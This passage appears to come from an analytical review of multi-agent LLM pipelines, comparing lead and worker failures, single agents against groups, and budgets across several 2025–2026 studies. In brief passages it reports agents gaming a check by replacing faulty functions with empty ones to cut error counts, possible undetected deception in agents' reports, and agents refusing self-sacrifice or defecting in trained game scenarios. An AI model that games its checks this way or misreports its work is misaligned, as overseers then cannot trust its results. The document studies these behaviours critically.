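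*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) presents a newer taxonomy based on 3,211 failed runs. A sample of 50 covered all six broad categories but only about 81 per cent of the 26 specific ones. Poor information sharing was among the rarest labels, which is surprising given how many conflicting figures Zhang and colleagues saw disappear between workers and lead. Perhaps annotators, like leads, have trouble noticing what an agent left out.

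### Counting the lead's errors

Zhu and colleagues built four pipelines and had annotators read each failure and attribute it to the lead or a worker. Errors in planning or in choosing a worker counted as the lead's, and errors in using tools counted as a worker's. The lead was GPT-4o, and the workers were GPT-4 or GPT-4o. The pipelines wrote research reports, did coding and file work, operated a web browser, and answered questions from news and a database of linked facts.

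In the paper's four pipelines, the lead was responsible for 67.7 per cent of failures on average, and the workers for the rest. The lead's share was highest in the question-answering pipeline, at 79.0 per cent, where it often failed to reconcile conflicting reports. The workers' share was highest in the browser pipeline, at 36.2 per cent, because of broken image links and unexpected pages. If the average weights all four pipelines equally, the workers' share in each of the other two was also about 36 per cent.

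If the only two labels are lead error and worker error, every failure in a handover has to count against one side. A lead that can't reconcile two reports gets the blame even if the workers left out the detail it needed to do so.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge another bias. A lead can often recover from a worker's error by reorganizing the remaining tasks, in which case the error doesn't show up as a failure. But each recovery gives the lead more to keep track of, and it may later lose its place, get stuck in a loop or stop too early. The annotators then record a failure by the lead. The 67.7 per cent therefore measures where runs broke down, and some of those breakdowns may have started with workers' errors.

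### Different leads with the same workers

To compare leads, Zhu and colleagues needed tasks in which they could check every step, so they built them by working backwards from known answers. They based one task on a question about when the director of *The White Ribbon* was born. Its steps were to identify the film from its poster, find the director, find his year of birth and add the film to a playlist. A program supplied the tool results each step needed. Two language models and then human experts checked that the evidence led to the answers.

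The final set had 679 tasks and seven specialized workers. About two dozen models served as lead, each with the same workers. The table gives selected results, all out of 100. A lead completed a task only if every checkpoint in it was right.

| Lead | Match with the expected order of workers | Checkpoints passed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.3 | 53.3 | 44.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.2 | 39.3 | 36.1 |
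| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 51.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 80.1 | 42.9 | 29.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.4 | 60.8 | 29.3 |
| GPT-5 | 33.3 | 25.1 | 11.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5 | 31.6 | 7.4 |

All of these models are from 2025 or earlier. The spread from 7.4 to 44.1 shows that the choice of lead can make a very large difference. It doesn't show that the lead matters more than the workers, because Zhu and colleagues never varied the workers.

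Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed nearly twice as many checkpoints as the older and smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku but completed slightly fewer tasks. It must have missed a checkpoint or two in many tasks it otherwise handled well. Under all-or-nothing scoring, those tasks count as failures, just like tasks that went wrong from the start.

### A formula for the lead's uncertainty

Zhu and colleagues also propose a theory of why leads fail. At each step, the lead has some probability of choosing each worker. They measure how spread out these probabilities are with Shannon entropy,

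H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of choosing worker i. A lead certain to choose one worker has an entropy of 0 bits. A lead torn equally between two has 1 bit, and one with no preference among seven has log₂ 7, or about 2.81 bits, which is the maximum.

Their formula for how this entropy changes over the steps of a run is

H(t) = A e^(−γt) sin(ωt + φ) + β ln(t + 1) + H₀.

| Part | Effect on the curve | Zhu and colleagues' interpretation |
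|---|---|---|
| A | Sets the size of the initial swing | Complexity of the task |
| e^(−γt) | Shrinks the swing, faster when γ is larger | How efficiently the lead settles on a solution |
| sin(ωt + φ) | Makes the curve rise and fall, faster when ω is larger; φ sets where it starts | Switching between exploring and committing, starting from the wording of the query |
| β ln(t + 1) | Adds a rise that is steep at first and then slows | Growing confusion as the context fills up |
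| H₀ | Moves the whole curve up or down | The model's built-in randomness |

The first three parts come from an analogy with a weight on a spring. The lead is supposed to overshoot the right choice, swing back and settle. The logarithm comes from diffusion, the process that spreads a drop of ink through water, with each new report in the context acting as a source of noise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a fitted β of 0.87, so by step 6 this term adds 0.87 × ln 7, or about 1.7 bits. For DeepSeek-V3.1, with a β of 1.37, it adds about 2.7 bits.

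The curve fits the six leads that Zhu and colleagues examined closely, but the good fit is weak evidence. The formula has six adjustable numbers, and the main analysis covers six steps with one average value each, so the curve could follow almost any pattern.

The fitted numbers are also hard to reconcile with their interpretations. Zhu and colleagues describe GPT-4.1 as having an initial entropy of 8.4, which is three times the maximum possible with seven workers. The formula avoids an impossible result only because damping cuts the swing to at most 1.8 bits by step 1, where the data begin. The swings hardly appear, because in all six fits they lose about 98 per cent or more of their size before completing one cycle.

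The diffusion analogy has a similar problem. In the derivation, faster spreading changes only the constant in the formula, so β should be the same for every lead. The fitted values range from 0.87 to 1.37, and Zhu and colleagues treat β as a trait of each model. Even as a trait, β predicts little by itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 both have a β of 0.94, but Gemini passed 53 per cent of its checkpoints and GPT-4.1 passed 37 per cent.

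At least some of the rising entropy could simply reflect different tasks needing different workers at later steps. Zhu and colleagues pooled the choices of all the leads, so those choices would spread out even if every lead were completely certain. The most-chosen worker's share fell from 67.7 per cent at step 1 to at most about 22 per cent by step 6. In a longer, 12-step test, entropy and step-by-step success had a correlation of −0.73, but later steps could be both more varied and harder without one causing the other. Zhu and colleagues could also have used that test to predict steps 7 to 12 from the first six, but they fitted the curve again instead.

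The paper's best evidence comes from an experiment that changed what the lead read. Replacing the workers' reports with correct evidence reduced A from 3.16 to 0.49, and inserting errors raised it to 9.85. Both changes are in the direction the theory predicts. The other parameters fit the theory less well. The paper says that the errors raised γ to 1.20, but the baseline it reports is 1.56, and β fell in both conditions. So the formula compactly describes how leads' choices vary, but it doesn't yet explain why leads fail.

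The result for A also weakens the earlier case for blaming the lead. If clean reports remove most of the variation in the lead's choices, much of its apparent inconsistency comes from the workers.

### The reasoning trap

GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, both known for long reasoning, did badly as leads. Zhu and colleagues call this the "reasoning trap". They think a model's own long reasoning crowds out the instructions and reports in its context, so it loses track of what the workers found.

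The most convincing evidence comes from comparing different settings of the same model. Switching GPT-5 from high to low reasoning effort cut its token use by about 69 per cent and raised the share of checkpoints it passed from 25.1 to 30.2 per cent. Turning off reasoning in Qwen3-Max raised its share from about 30 to 41 per cent.

The proposed cause is less certain. If reasoning crowds out the workers' reports, reasoning models should carry fewer details from one step to the next. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 did score low on a measure of how well details are carried forward. But o4-mini, another reasoning model, scored 69.8, higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 66.2, and still completed only 10.8 per cent of tasks. The instructions may also have put careful models at a disadvantage. They required the lead to treat intermediate results as true when planning and to create checking tasks only when there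 was a clear sign of error. A model that reasons longer might add such checks anyway and depart from the expected sequence.

The trap may not apply to newer models. GPT-5.4, a successor to GPT-5, was the best of the ten leads in SwarmBench.

### Strong workers under a weak lead

Kim and colleagues varied the strength of leads and workers separately, and their result seems to point the other way. They tested centralized groups on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult research questions with a fixed collection of documents. In each of three model families, strong workers under a weak lead did better than weak workers under a strong lead. The strong and weak models were GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

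With Anthropic's models, the group with the weak lead beat the group in which every agent was strong, by 42 to 32 per cent. This is probably not a reason to choose weak leads, because Kim and colleagues used at most 100 questions per arrangement on this benchmark, so the 10-point gap has a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way. With OpenAI's and Google's models, mixed groups did worse than all-strong ones.

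The two studies are compatible, because the share of failures an agent causes is different from how much a better model in its place would help. Suppose the lead causes 68 of 100 failures and the workers cause 32. If a stronger lead would avoid 10 of its failures and stronger workers would avoid 20 of theirs, upgrading the workers would help twice as much. Stronger workers also send better reports, which could prevent some of the failures that annotators would otherwise blame on the lead.

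The lead's job also differs. In Zhu and colleagues' tasks, the lead had to choose the right specialist out of seven at every step, and a wrong choice could ruin the run. On BrowseComp-Plus, the workers do the searching and reading, where most of the difficulty lies. Lu and colleagues, who built their experiments on Kim and colleagues' software, describe a lead with few choices to make. It gives one subtask to each worker, and the software substitutes a generic plan if the lead's is unusable.

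### How the method changes who matters

Lu and colleagues changed one agent at a time and measured the effect on success, rather than reading logs to assign blame. They tried removing the agent, giving it a different model and improving its prompt, and each type of change produced a different ranking of the agents.

Measuring an agent's contribution by removing it can give different scores depending on the method. Suppose two agents have identical skills, and a group succeeds 80 per cent of the time if it includes at least one of them but never succeeds without them. Leave-one-out, which removes one agent at a time from the full group, gives both a score of zero because the other can still do the work. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages an agent's effect over all combinations of the other agents, and credits each with 40 percentage points. Lu and colleagues saw this on WorkBench,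 a set of office tasks in which two workers had the same role. Leave-one-out rated most of the agents as nearly irrelevant, while the Shapley value credited them for their contributions to smaller groups.

Asking a language model to predict the effect of removing an agent takes less compute than actually removing it, but the predictions are often wrong and exaggerate the importance of some agents, particularly leads. In centralized groups on BrowseComp-Plus, the models' predictions assigned almost all the importance to one agent, whereas actual removals showed that it was spread much more widely. A developer who relies on these predictions would probably put too much effort into the lead.

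The ranking also depends on what counts as a failure, because the same agents can help on one measure and hurt on another. In a medical system, Lu and colleagues replaced the model behind the agents acting as specialist doctors, which slightly lowered diagnostic accuracy but raised the system's score on medical ethics by 6 points.

### Losing the lead and losing a worker

Lu and colleagues found that removing the lead agent did the most damage in every centralized and hybrid group. The lead's Shapley value corresponds to a drop in success of 16 to 34 percentage points, while the median effect of a removal across all the agents and arrangements they tested was 2.6 points. Replacing the lead's model, GPT-5.4, with the open model GPT-OSS-120B changed success by between −4 and +3 points. In these groups, having a lead mattered much more than which of the two models filled the role.

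Part of the damage from removing an agent comes from how engineers connected the agents. In a centralized group, removing the lead cuts every connection at once. Lu and colleagues warn that when a group can no longer run, scoring it as a failure confuses the removed agent's contribution to the task with its role in keeping the software working.

Losing a worker can be just as serious when no other agent has its tools. On a set of programming problems, Lu and colleagues let only one worker edit the program. In groups without a lead, removing this worker lowered performance by more than 60 points. The two identical workers on WorkBench, by contrast, could largely cover for each other. The difference between lead and worker therefore depends on which abilities and connections the engineers gave to only one agent.

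When a pipeline fails after losing its lead, the failure is weaker evidence of integration than the size of the loss suggests. Lu and colleagues also ran the same kinds of workers in groups designed without a lead, and those groups still completed tasks. The workers in the failed pipeline had lost the place where they combined their findings, and different software could provide another. They are more like wasps that have lost their queen than the cells of a mouse without a brain.

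The lead depends on the workers too. In Lu and colleagues' groups, it has no tools for acting on the task, so it could do little alone except write a plan. The engineers chose that too. Claude Code's lead can carry on without any workers because it can read and edit files itself. Even a lead trained with particular workers, such as E3-Orch's, isn't necessarily tied to them.

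## Central direction compared with one agent and with other arrangements

Removing the lead from a pipeline shows how much the pipeline depends on it, but not whether the task needed a pipeline. To test that, researchers compare the pipeline with one agent doing the whole task, or with a group of agents arranged differently.

### Anthropic's gain and its token bill

In June 2025 Anthropic reported that its Research system, with Claude Opus 4 leading Claude Sonnet 4 workers, outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2 per cent on an internal research test. This is a relative gain, so if the single agent had scored 40 out of 100, the Research system would have scored about 76.

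The group also did far more work. In Anthropic's data, agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many, nearly four times as many as a single agent. Anthropic wrote that such systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". Its evidence came from a separate test, BrowseComp, where token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variance in performance. Token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95 per cent.

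These are correlations on a different test, so they don't show that tokens produced 80 per cent of the 90.2 per cent gain. Tokens and architecture also aren't entirely competing explanations, because separate context windows let the group use more tokens. But Anthropic's comparison can't distinguish the effect of the lead's direction from the effect of the extra tokens. Doing so would require testing a single agent with the same number of tokens, or several agents with no lead.

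### Six benchmarks and five arrangements

Kim and colleagues tried to hold the budget constant, and gave single agents and groups in the four arrangements the same prompts and tools. The models came from OpenAI (GPT-5 nano to GPT-5), Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Pro) and Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 4.5). When they summarized the study for Google in January 2026, it covered 180 combinations of nine models, five arrangements (counting the single agent) and four benchmarks. The revised version adds SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, with eight models each, for a total of 260 combinations.

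The table shows the average percentage of tasks completed. Some entries are calculated from the relative changes or the individual models' scores in the revised version.

| Benchmark | Task | One agent | Centralized | Decentralized | Independent | Centralized relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 35 | 63 | 61 | 55 | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Research questions | 32 | 32 | 35 | 21 | +0.2% |
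| WorkBench | Office tasks | 63 | 62 | 66 | 56 | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 52 | 51 | 49 | 44 | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34 | 28 | 32 | 35 | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting in Minecraft | 57 | 28 | 33 | 17 | −50.3% |

Each combination covered 50 to 100 tasks on four of the benchmarks but only 20 each on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, where each model's score has a margin of error of about 20 points either way.

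Kim and colleagues give mean success rates of 0.463 for centralized groups and 0.466 for single agents. They say these means cover all six benchmarks, but the figures match the averages for the original four. Averaging all six gives about 0.439 for centralized groups and 0.455 for single agents. By either average, centralized groups did no better overall, because a 28-point gain on Finance Agent roughly cancelled a 29-point loss on PlanCraft.

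Central direction didn't clearly beat the alternatives either. Decentralized groups, in which the agents debate without a lead, did better than centralized ones on four of the six benchmarks, though mostly by small margins. Hybrid groups had a mean success rate of 0.452.

### Splitting three steps among three workers

One PlanCraft task was to make a diorite wall. A single agent looked up the recipe, which calls for six pieces of diorite in a two-by-three pattern. It then moved the diorite into the crafting grid and made the wall, finishing in three turns.

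In the centralized group, the lead split this into three jobs and assigned one worker to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. Kim and colleagues call the first two jobs redundant because looking up a recipe is instantaneous and every agent can see the inventory. The single agent also looked up the recipe, so the lookup itself was useful. The waste came from giving it to a separate worker, which then had to pass the recipe through the lead to the crafting worker.

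The lead's mistake was to divide the task at all, even though its plan had three separate parts with no gaps and no two workers had the same job, so better briefs would not have helped much.

Financial analysis divides more naturally into separate tasks. Kim and colleagues describe a single agent that searched for merger news, then looked through company filings, and was still exploring one source after another at turn 7. In the centralized group, three workers could start without each other's results, one on news and regulation, one on filings and one on the effect on operations. The lead then combined their findings.

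Even on the finance tasks, most of the gain didn't depend on a lead agent. Independent groups, whose agents never communicate, completed about 55 per cent of the tasks, about 20 points more than one agent and about 8 fewer than a centralized group. These groups resemble Queller and Strassmann's clone of aphids, whose members have almost no conflict but do little for one another. Three independent agents can cover more of a financial question than one, so a group's higher score isn't by itself evidence of much cooperation.

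Working together had a clearer benefit on BrowseComp-Plus. Groups whose agents worked independently scored about 21 per cent, compared with 32 for a single agent. Adding a lead raised the group's score to 32, but debate without a lead raised it to 35.

### What the groups spent

Kim and colleagues measure a group's extra work in turns, where a turn is one exchange of reasoning and response. Single agents took 7.2 turns per task on average and centralized groups took 27.7. The overhead is therefore

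(27.7 − 7.2) ÷ 7.2 = 2.85, or 285 per cent.

They define efficiency as the success rate divided by the relative number of turns. For centralized groups this is

0.463 ÷ (27.7 ÷ 7.2) = 0.120,

compared with 0.466 for a single agent. The table gives these figures for every arrangement, along with two measures of error and one of redundancy. The row for failures is calculated from the success rates.

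| Measure | One agent | Independent | Decentralized | Centralized | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.466 | 0.370 | 0.477 | 0.463 | 0.452 |
| Turns | 7.2 | 11.4 | 26.1 | 27.7 | 44.3 |
| Overhead | 0% | 58% | 263% | 285% | 515% |
| Efficiency | 0.466 | 0.234 | 0.132 | 0.120 | 0.074 |
| Trace-level error amplification | 1.0 | 17.2 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| Failures relative to one agent | 1.00 | 1.18 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
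| Redundancy | 0 | 0.48 ± 0.09 | 0.50 ± 0.06 | 0.41 ± 0.06 | 0.46 ± 0.04 |

This measure of efficiency favors groups that take few turns, so independent groups score highest on it despite having the lowest success rate. Counting turns also ignores the time workers save by running in parallel.

The figures raise doubts about whether the budgets were equal. Kim and colleagues say they matched total reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per trial. But they report 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for single agents and 21.5 for centralized groups. Since the two had almost the same success rate, the groups must have used about three times as many of the tokens this measure counts. The iteration limits also differed. A single agent could run for 10 iterations, while three workers with three iterations each per round, for up to five rounds, could run for a total of 45, not counting the lead's.

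*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), an audit of how nine studies compare groups with single models, classes the budgets of Kim and colleagues as only approximately matched. It also proposes a useful rule for unequal budgets. A group's win shows that coordination helps only if the baseline used at least as much of the resource in question, while a loss shows that coordination doesn't help if the baseline used no more.

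By this rule, the poor result on PlanCraft is still valid, because the single agent did better with fewer resources. The finance result is weaker evidence for coordination, since the single agent may have missed sources because it had only ten iterations to look for them.

### Does a lead catch errors?

In the January summary, Kim and colleagues wrote that independent groups amplified errors 17.2 times and centralized groups 4.4 times. They attributed the lower figure to the lead agent, which acted as a "validation bottleneck", and described amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result.

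The figures 17.2 and 4.4 can't be ratios of wrong results, because single agents failed on 53.4 per cent of tasks, and even a group that failed on every task would fail only 1.87 times as often. In the revised version, Kim and colleagues call the figures trace-level estimates and redefine them as the extra computational work that coordination failures cause. They estimated them by analysing the tokens in the agents' logs.

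The revised version also defines a task-level ratio, which is the group's failure rate divided by the single agent's. Centralized groups failed about as often as single agents, with a ratio of (1 − 0.463) ÷ (1 − 0.466), or about 1.01. Independent groups failed about 18 per cent more often, a ratio of about 1.18. Kim and colleagues report task-level ratios of roughly 1.1 to 1.3, but by their own success rates only the independent groups fall in that range.

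They also tested whether error amplification predicts performance, using a regression that holds the other factors constant. Error amplification had no significant effect by itself (p = 0.658) or in combination with the number of tools (p = 0.332), but it did in combination with the single agent's success rate (p = 0.022). Arrangements with high amplification did worse, relative to the others, where single agents were already doing well. This effect remained significant in a check that accounted for all the data coming from six benchmarks, but it wasn't among the three effects that remained significant after a correction for testing many factors at once.

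None of these results, significant or not, is much evidence about checking. Kim and colleagues describe error amplification, overhead, message density, redundancy and efficiency as constants, with one value for each arrangement. At most four such measures can vary independently across five arrangements, so a regression can't isolate the effects of all five.

Rates of particular mistakes are better evidence. Kim and colleagues found logical contradictions at a rate of 16.8 per cent in independent groups, 11.5 per cent in decentralized groups and 9.1 per cent in centralized ones. For omitted context, the rates were 24.1, 11.2 and 8.3 per cent. A lead that combines reports could plausibly catch both kinds of mistake, but agents in decentralized groups achieve much of the same reduction by checking one another.

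In a centralized group, a lead agent divides the task and can ask for further rounds, so the group differs from an independent one in more than checking. To measure what checking contributes, researchers would have to remove only the checking.

### How much the workers overlap

Average redundancy was lowest in centralized groups, at 0.41, and highest in decentralized ones, at 0.50. This is weak evidence that a lead reduces duplicated work, because the spreads around the two averages overlap (0.35 to 0.47 and 0.44 to 0.56). Independent groups, which had no lead, averaged 0.48, only 0.07 more than centralized groups.

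It is also unclear what the numbers measure, because Kim and colleagues define redundancy in two ways. They first define it as the average similarity of the agents' outputs, which they calculate by turning each output into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. Later they define it as the fraction of subtasks that more than one agent performed. The two definitions can give different results. Two workers who look up the revenue of two different companies may write very similar reports without duplicating any work. The three workers on the diorite wall would score zero on the second definition because each had a different job, even though two of the jobs were unnecessary.

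Redundancy is also only weakly linked to success. Redundancy above 0.50 went with slightly lower success (r = −0.136), which accounts for under 2 per cent of the variance. The regression suggests that redundancy becomes a little more helpful as the number of agents grows. Kim and colleagues estimate a gain of about 5 per cent for four agents by multiplying the coefficient by the raw redundancy and the number of agents. But the regression uses standardized values, and they warn against this kind of multiplication when interpreting another coefficient.

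### When one agent is already good enough

Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45 per cent of tasks. The threshold comes from two terms in the regression, whose combined effect is

0.040a − 0.236ab,

where a stands for the number of agents and b for the single agent's success rate, both standardized. More agents raise the predicted performance only while b is below 0.040 ÷ 0.236, or 0.17. That is 0.17 standard deviations above the average, which Kim and colleagues convert to about 45 per cent.

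The threshold is imprecise because it depends on the estimate of 0.040, which has a 95 per cent interval from −0.074 to 0.155. The lower end of that interval would put the threshold 0.31 standard deviations below the average, and the upper end would put it 0.66 above.

Kim and colleagues call this saturation their most robust finding, but the p-value of the combined term ab rises from 0.004 to 0.105 once they allow for the data coming from only six benchmarks. The term that holds up best in their checks is the single agent's success rate by itself, which remains significant with a positive coefficient. This shows only that groups tend to do well where single agents do well, which would be true even if extra agents never stopped helping.

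They also checked the threshold on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, where it correctly predicted 94 per cent of 16 cases. The individual scores reproduce this figure if a group counts as helping whenever the best of the four arrangements beats the single agent. With only 20 tasks per score, the best of four will often win by luck. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5 mini completed 30 per cent of tasks alone and 15 per cent in a centralized group, yet the case counts as a success for groups because the independent arrangement completed 45 per cent. For centralized groups alone, the threshold is right in 12 of the 16 cases.

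In the published version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe the threshold more cautiously, as "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". That seems fair, because the details about coordination add very little to the regression's explanatory power. The complete regression explains 37.3 per cent of the variance in held-out results, while a version that includes only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36.0 per cent.

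The revised study also tested three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus. Centralized groups beat single agents with all of them, by 48 to 45 per cent for GPT-5.2, 44 to 36 for Gemini 3 Pro and 48 to 34 for Gemini 3 Flash. The regression wrongly predicted for all three models that the hybrid arrangement would be best. These models also have successors now, so it remains open whether the strongest current models still benefit from working in a group on such tasks.

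### Equal budgets in 2026

Several studies from 2026 control the budget more directly, and they don't agree.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit shows that a group's measured advantage over a single model can depend on the baseline. Of 123 comparisons in which a group beat a model's single answer, 53 showed no advantage once the model could answer several times and take a vote. In one of the audited studies, single answers were right 67.0 per cent of the time on average, and five debating agents reached 71.5 per cent. A majority vote among the same five agents before they debated reached 74.7 per cent, so the debate lost part of the gain from combining their separate answers.

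Most of that evidence concerns debate. Tran and Kiela also tested a design closer to an orchestrator–worker pipeline, in which a planner splits a question, workers solve the parts in parallel and another call combines their answers. They gave this design and single agents the same number of thinking tokens, which are spent on reasoning before an answer. With 500 tokens, single agents averaged 39.0 per cent on two sets of questions that require several linked facts, and the parallel design averaged 34.2 per cent. With only 100 tokens, single agents averaged 29.0 per cent and the parallel design 32.2 per cent, but Tran and Kiela say that neither approach produces useful reasoning with so few tokens.

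Their questions suit a single agent because the whole task fits easily in one context window and doesn't need the extra space that the workers' separate windows provide. The models, from the Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 families, also date from 2025.

*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) instead equalizes the number of model calls. Tuning a single agent raised its success rate by 9.7 points, and a tuned team led by a planner scored 11.2 points above the same starting point. The 1.5-point difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.80). With two to three times the compute, the team tied with the single agent at 73.9 per cent.

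Other studies find that a group still outperforms a single agent. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) compares orchestrated and single agents on data analysis. GPT-5.5 gained 37 to 47 points from orchestration on some benchmarks, and on most of those the single agent answered nearly every question without using a tool. More tool use explains only part of the gap, since forcing the single agent to act before answering, or to make as many calls as the orchestrated one, closed 7 to 37 per cent of it.

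This fits the SwarmBench comparison described earlier, where Gao and colleagues' group beat an equally expensive single agent on three of four tasks. *ClinicalAgents* (2026) reports that its medical system, built on GPT-5.2, scored 0.511, while a vote among seven runs of a simpler pipeline scored about 0.458. The system used about 22 per cent of the vote's tokens, which counts in its favour by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule. However, going from three runs to seven had raised the vote's score by only 0.001, so the seven-run vote is not a very demanding baseline for the tokens it uses. The comparison also comes from the system's own developers.

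The disagreement probably depends more on how the single agent was failing than on budgets. A model that gives up early or answers from memory can gain a lot from a structure that makes it investigate, while extra calls alone may not change how it works. A lead has less to fix when the single agent already works through the problem. *Same Context, Different Agents* found larger gains where the single agent was weaker, with a correlation of −0.65 across 35 pairs of models and benchmarks. Part of that correlation arises because the gain is the group's score minus the single agent's, so a single-agent score that is low by chance makes the gain look larger.

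Even when a group outperforms a single agent, the gain may not justify the cost. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compares a single agent with a planner-executor pair on business software. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the pair completed 74.8 per cent of tasks and the single agent 72.7 per cent, but the pair cost 43 per cent more. On one platform, most of the tasks where the pair did better were hard ones that chained several dependent steps. This seems to conflict with the PlanCraft result, where dependent steps made splitting the work harmful. A planner that explores first and then hands over the whole job may avoid the problem, because it does not divide the execution among several workers.

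A lead that could tell which tasks to divide would avoid losses like those on PlanCraft, but newer models aren't reliably good at this. In *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of when and how models delegate, GPT-5.6 Sol had an over-delegation rate of 93.5 per cent, and both it and Claude Sonnet 5 finished near the bottom of the overall ranking. Even in a version of the benchmark with near-perfect decisions about when to delegate, the extra cost brought greater efficiency but not necessarily better results.

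## Whether the parts of a pipeline have anything to conflict about

Most of the failures described so far left the user worse off, but it isn't obvious that any agent gained from them. A group that coordinates badly can still score low on conflict in Queller and Strassmann's test, so a pipeline's conflict score depends on whether its agents have opposed aims or share an aim and fail to achieve it.

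### Conflict of interest and other kinds of trouble

Bourke uses "conflict" only where members of a group have different fitness optima, meaning that what best spreads one member's genes doesn't best spread another's. He distinguishes this from a trade-off. An animal has to divide its resources between staying alive and reproducing, but its body cells and reproductive cells are genetically identical, apart from mutations, so the same division is best for all of them. This is a trade-off, though people sometimes call it a conflict between the two kinds of cell. Pipelines have trade-offs too, because tokens used for searching aren't available for checking, even if every agent is working towards the same report.

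Model instances have no genes to spread, so applying the idea to them requires a substitute for fitness. The obvious substitute is whatever an agent's training or instructions make it pursue. Two agents have a conflict of interest if one can get more of what it pursues only by leaving the other with less. A rough test is whether they would still disagree if both had all the facts and made no mistakes.

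| Breakdown | Likely cause | Would it survive full information? |
|---|---|---|
| Two workers both research 2025 supply chains | A vague brief | No |
| A worker guesses the wrong year for a novel | Error | No |
| Reports omit one of two contradictory figures | Lost information | No |
| Sixteen agents overwrite each other's fixes for one bug | No division of the work | No |
| Cursor's planners keep reversing each other's changes | Two planners deciding the same question | Possibly |
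| Agents translating Bun replace faulty functions with empty ones | Pursuing fewer errors instead of working code | Possibly |

Cursor's planners knew about each other, so missing information can't fully explain their conflicts. But neither planner had anything to gain from winning, and merge conflicts fell sharply after Cursor had one planner settle each question and made other changes.

The names of some failures can wrongly suggest that agents have conflicting aims. MAST's "inter-agent misalignment" includes agents that ignore a message or drift off the task. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) lists "consistency conflicts" among the problems that teams of models share with networks of computers. Such a conflict can occur when two computers hold different versions of a file, even though neither has a stake in which version survives.

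A false statement in an agent's report often doesn't show whether the agent misunderstood its material or meant to mislead. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) faced this difficulty in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, for which they used AI agents, often managing large trees of subagents, to analyse about 1,300 transcripts of other agents' work. These assistants made errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time. The investigators noticed no specific lies, but they weren't confident that they would have detected one.

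### The case for a low score

A worker bee can gain by cheating her colony because she can lay eggs, whereas a pipeline worker has no offspring. Its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, normally stay the same whatever happens during a run, so outdoing another worker doesn't make that behaviour more common in future. Many workers also stop after one report, so they have no later use for anything they gain. If the lead and the workers run on the same model, they have the same training, which makes them look like clones of one another.

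A worker may also lack the information it needs to compete. If it starts with a fresh context window, it may not know that other workers exist, much as honeybee workers can't tell full sisters from half-sisters.

Training doesn't necessarily introduce conflict. Both the Kimi Team and Liu and colleagues trained only the lead agent, so the workers, which stayed fixed, couldn't learn to compete. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* describes an earlier example, Puppeteer, in which a central agent learns which worker should act next while the workers stay fixed.

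Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, instead trained the whole group together. A "CEO" agent hires up to eight specialists, all running on the same weights. The training adds up the rewards that all the agents earn and gives every agent credit for the total. A specialist that earned one point by costing a teammate one point would therefore gain nothing. The share of runs in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10 per cent to nearly 60 per cent during training. (These were runs with at least two specialists.)

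But shared weights don't align interests the way shared genes do. A model instance acts on its context, which can give two copies opposing goals, as when a chess program plays itself.

Zarov and colleagues tested their model in a public goods game, in which players contribute to a shared fund or keep their money. Everyone benefits from the fund, but each player does better by keeping its money while others contribute. Average contributions were 81 per cent of the players' money halfway through training, then fell to 31 per cent, and ended at about half. In a version where players could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94 and 97 per cent. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) similarly found that cooperation among small trained models depended on the incentives in each task, and that a rising reward didn't show that the models were cooperating.

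A prompt can also give an agent a stake in the outcome. In another of Zarov and colleagues' scenarios, two of eight crew members had to leave and die so that the air would last for the others. The agents had lives to lose only within the story, but in 2 of the 30 runs with the final model, most of those chosen by lot refused to go, nobody volunteered and the air ran out.

Agents whose interests agree can still fail to cooperate because they don't trust one another. In a stag hunt, each of eight agents chose between a hare, which guaranteed a modest reward, and a stag, which gave a larger reward only if at least six agents chose it. They would all have done best by choosing the stag together, but the share choosing it fell from 98 to 56 per cent over training, and the agents increasingly mentioned the safety of the guaranteed reward in their reasoning.

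### The objection from car parts

A car's engine, gearbox and wheels work together closely and never conflict, so a test of high cooperation and low conflict, taken literally, would rate a car above a honeybee colony. The natural objection is that car parts have no interests, so their lack of conflict is not evidence that the car is an organism. The same objection applies to pipelines, because the argument that they have little conflict also relied on workers having nothing to gain. The more convincing that argument is, the less a pipeline's low conflict score supports calling it an organism.

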